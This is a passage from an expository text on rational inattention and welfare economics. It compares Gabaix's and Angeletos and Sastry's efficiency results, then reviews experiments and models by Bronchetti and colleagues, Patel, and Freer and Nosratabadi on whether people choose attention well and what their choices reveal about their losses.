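Gabaix's condition fails in this economy even though everyone is equally attentive, because the noise in each person's signal is different. At any moment, some people think coconuts are cheap and others think they are expensive. If only goods count as welfare, these people could gain by trading. The planner in Angeletos and Sastry's model cannot order those trades, because each person's consumption can depend only on her own signal.

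Their main theorem covers any number of goods. It shows that if attention costs are invariant, every equilibrium is constrained efficient, meaning that a planner with the same cognitive limits could not improve on it. Attention costs are invariant if the cost of a signal depends on what it reveals, not on how prices are labelled or spaced. Mutual information has this property.

In their proof, Angeletos and Sastry first translate the economy into an attentive "twin", where a consumer's utility is the most she can get from a given average consumption plan after choosing her signals and subtracting her attention cost. This makes the attention problem part of her preferences, so the textbook proof applies. They then let the planner replace prices with any other message. This could help only if the cost of attention depended on how the message varied, and invariance rules that out.

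| | Gabaix | Angeletos and Sastry |
|---|---|---|
| How people come to be inattentive | Any process that distorts the prices they perceive | They choose their attention optimally, at a cost |
| What the planner values | Utility from goods | Utility from goods minus attention costs |
| What the planner may do | Move goods between people freely | Change how people use their signals, and replace prices with messages |
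| Insurance against one's own mistakes | None | Complete |
| When the equilibrium is efficient | When people perceive relative prices alike | When attention costs are invariant |

In a 2019 version of their paper, Angeletos and Sastry attribute Gabaix's result either to irrational inattention or to the "wrong" efficiency benchmark. The criticism is fair if people choose their attention well. Gabaix's result does not rely on that assumption, so it still identifies possible gains from trade when people overlook prices by accident. A government needs to know why people are inattentive before it can use either theorem to decide what to do.

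The insurance assumption matters less for small purchases than for large ones. Angeletos and Sastry consider a shopper who makes independent mistakes each week and settles her budget through a bank account. Over many weeks, her overspending and underspending cancel out, so she needs almost no insurance. The assumption is much less plausible for someone buying a house. Without it, equilibrium can be inefficient because price changes redistribute income between people who cannot insure themselves, a problem economists have known about since the 1980s.

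Invariance is the assumption most at odds with the evidence. Suppose people see the price in the coconut economy with some noise, and the cost of a signal is 2 divided by the variance of the noise. The equilibrium still has $\rho=0.5$ and the same prices, but it is no longer efficient. Its attention cost is 0.5, and a planner could reduce that to 0.125, without changing anyone's consumption, by sending a message that varied twice as much as the price. If we take this cost function literally, quoting prices in cents would lower the cost even further, so the function makes sense only for a fixed way of displaying prices.

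Angeletos and Sastry call the source of this inefficiency a cognitive externality. When people attend closely to prices, their demand responds more strongly and prices vary less, which makes prices harder for everyone else to tell apart. With other costs, the externality has the opposite sign. If volatile prices are harder to follow, people pay too little attention, and the planner would like steadier prices. A small subsidy on coconuts would spread prices out, and a small tax would steady them. (The 2024 draft recommends the tax and the subsidy the wrong way round, which contradicts its own price formula.)

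Subjects in Dean and Neligh's red-ball experiment violated invariance under compression, a closely related property, which is evidence against invariance. Angeletos and Sastry conclude that cognitive externalities probably matter in practice, though they note that few experiments have studied attention to prices. Their result also complicates Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices save people from having to know anything else. It guarantees that prices make the best use of attention only under invariance, and in that case prices do not save any attention, because a planner could replace them with a blank message, let people learn about the state directly, and leave everyone equally well off.

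Benjamin Hébert and Jennifer La'O found a similar result for games with many players, in which each player can learn about the others' average action. As Angeletos and Sastry describe it, players choose information efficiently under two conditions. The game must be efficient when players' information is fixed, and information costs must satisfy a close relative of invariance. If the second condition fails, a player who makes average behaviour harder to learn about creates extra effort for everyone else but has no reason to take that into account.

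### Whether people choose their attention well

Angeletos and Sastry's theorem assumes that people choose their attention optimally. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) tested the closely related assumption that people correctly value tools that make it easier to pay attention, such as reminders.

Suppose a person receives a reward $r$ if she completes a task, and it costs her $K(q)$ to complete it with probability $q$. Her best value is

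$$V(r) = \max_q\,\{rq - K(q)\}.$$

When the reward rises slightly, her value rises by $q$ for each extra dollar. Any change she makes to $q$ has no first-order effect because $q$ was already optimal. If a tool raises her chance of success from $q_0$ to $q_1$, she should therefore pay $q_1-q_0$ more for it for each extra dollar of reward. Any annoyance from reminders doesn't affect this prediction because it is the same at every reward. In the running example, a tool that halved $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise her accuracy from 0.881 to 0.982. If the payoff for matching the state rose slightly, the amount she would pay for the tool should rise by about a tenth of that increase.

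In the first of three experiments, Bronchetti and colleagues enrolled 1,373 students and alumni of six colleges in an eight-week online coding course. They randomly varied the rewards for completing lessons and for using a tool that put the lessons in the participant's calendar. The tool helped people complete lessons, and larger rewards for lessons made more people use it. Use of the tool increased less than the theory predicts, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that people chose optimally.

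In the second experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus of \$3, \$4, \$11 or \$12 for completing a survey after a delay of between two days and six weeks. Before learning their bonus and delay, they stated how much they would pay for three reminder emails in each case. The third experiment paid 1,465 people to judge whether most of the equations in an image were correct. They could pay for an easier image, with either 10 equations instead of 100 or a much more lopsided mix of correct and incorrect ones.

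| Tool | Gain in success rate, percentage points | Predicted rise in willingness to pay per extra \$1 of reward | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of \$3 or \$4 | 29 | \$0.29 | \$0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of \$11 or \$12 | 16 | \$0.16 | \$0.02 |
| Fewer equations, first round | 19 | \$0.19 | \$0.10 |
| More lopsided mix, first round | 26 | \$0.26 | −\$0.01 |

Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%. Experience did not correct the error. In the second round of the equations task, willingness to pay rose by only \$0.03 per extra dollar for either tool. For the tool that shortened the task, the decline occurred mainly among people whose feedback showed they had done at least as well on the long version.

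The test can fail without a systematic bias. If nobody knows how well reminders work in a new setting, a whole group of rational people can make the same error. This explanation is less convincing because the test failed in three different settings, even after feedback.

These results weaken the case for treating every observed level of attention as optimal, but they do not show that attention has no cost. Some people did not use the planning tool even when Bronchetti and colleagues paid them to, which suggests that using it had real costs for them. People also completed the survey more often when the bonus was higher, and reminders then made less difference, as expected if they were trying harder to remember. They seem to adjust their effort to the stakes but undervalue help, which supports subsidising reminders more than forcing people to pay attention.

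### What choices reveal about losses

Even an analyst who leaves attention costs out of welfare needs to know whether people overlooked an option or disliked it. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) compares two explanations for why fewer people buy a product when its price rises. In a random-utility model, everyone notices the product but people value it differently. In Patel's attention model, everyone values it equally, but each person ignores it if its price is above a personal threshold.

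In Patel's example, a share $1-p/3$ of people buy the product at a price of $p$ dollars, up to \$3. The random-utility model fits this demand if people's valuations are spread evenly between \$0 and \$3. The attention model fits it if people's thresholds are spread evenly over the same range and everyone values the product at \$3 or more. If the price rises from \$1 to \$2, then in both models a third of people don't buy at either price, a third keep buying and lose \$1 each, and a third stop buying.

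The models imply different losses for the people who stop buying. If they value the product at between \$1 and \$2, each loses less than \$1, and the average loss over the whole population is \$0.50. If they stop only because they no longer notice the product, each loses at least \$2, and the average loss is at least \$1. Patel proves that the attention model fits any data that a random-utility model without income effects fits, and that the losses it implies are always at least as large.

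Patel's figures exclude attention costs. If people ignore expensive products because considering them takes effort, their losses are smaller than the attention model implies. Patel also acknowledges that the method infers one person's valuation from other people's choices, because only those who still notice the product at high prices reveal what it is worth to them.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *On Welfare Analysis under Limited Attention*, show how little choices reveal about preferences without further assumptions. If a person may have considered only the option she chose, perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about her preferences. In the experimental data they analyse, 33% of subjects chose consistently and another 21% made inconsistent choices that were still uninformative, so the analyst learns nothing about the preferences of more than half of the subjects.

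They then assume that each person considered at least two options. This rules out fewer than 1% of the subjects whose behaviour fitted the original model. On average, the analyst can now identify an option that is certainly better than at least 40% of the others, up from less than 10%. Assuming that people considered at least four options raises the 40% to 70% but rules out 21% of the subjects.

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the posted price included the sales tax than when they saw the tax only at the till. If one treats purchases at the tax-inclusive price as fully informed, the difference shows how much the hidden tax distorts purchases, but not how much effort it would take to notice it.

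To measure that effort, an experimenter could offer the person in the running example the answer in advance. If the penalty is a real loss, she should pay up to 0.242 for it, 0.119 to avoid mistakes and 0.123 to save attention. Someone who makes equally many mistakes but finds attention effortless should pay only 0.119. The experimenter should also vary the payoff, because Bronchetti and colleagues' subjects undervalued help. With or without a real attention cost, a small rise in the payoff should raise her offer by 0.119 times as much. If her offer rises by less, she misjudges how much the answer would help her, and her offer doesn't reliably measure her effort.
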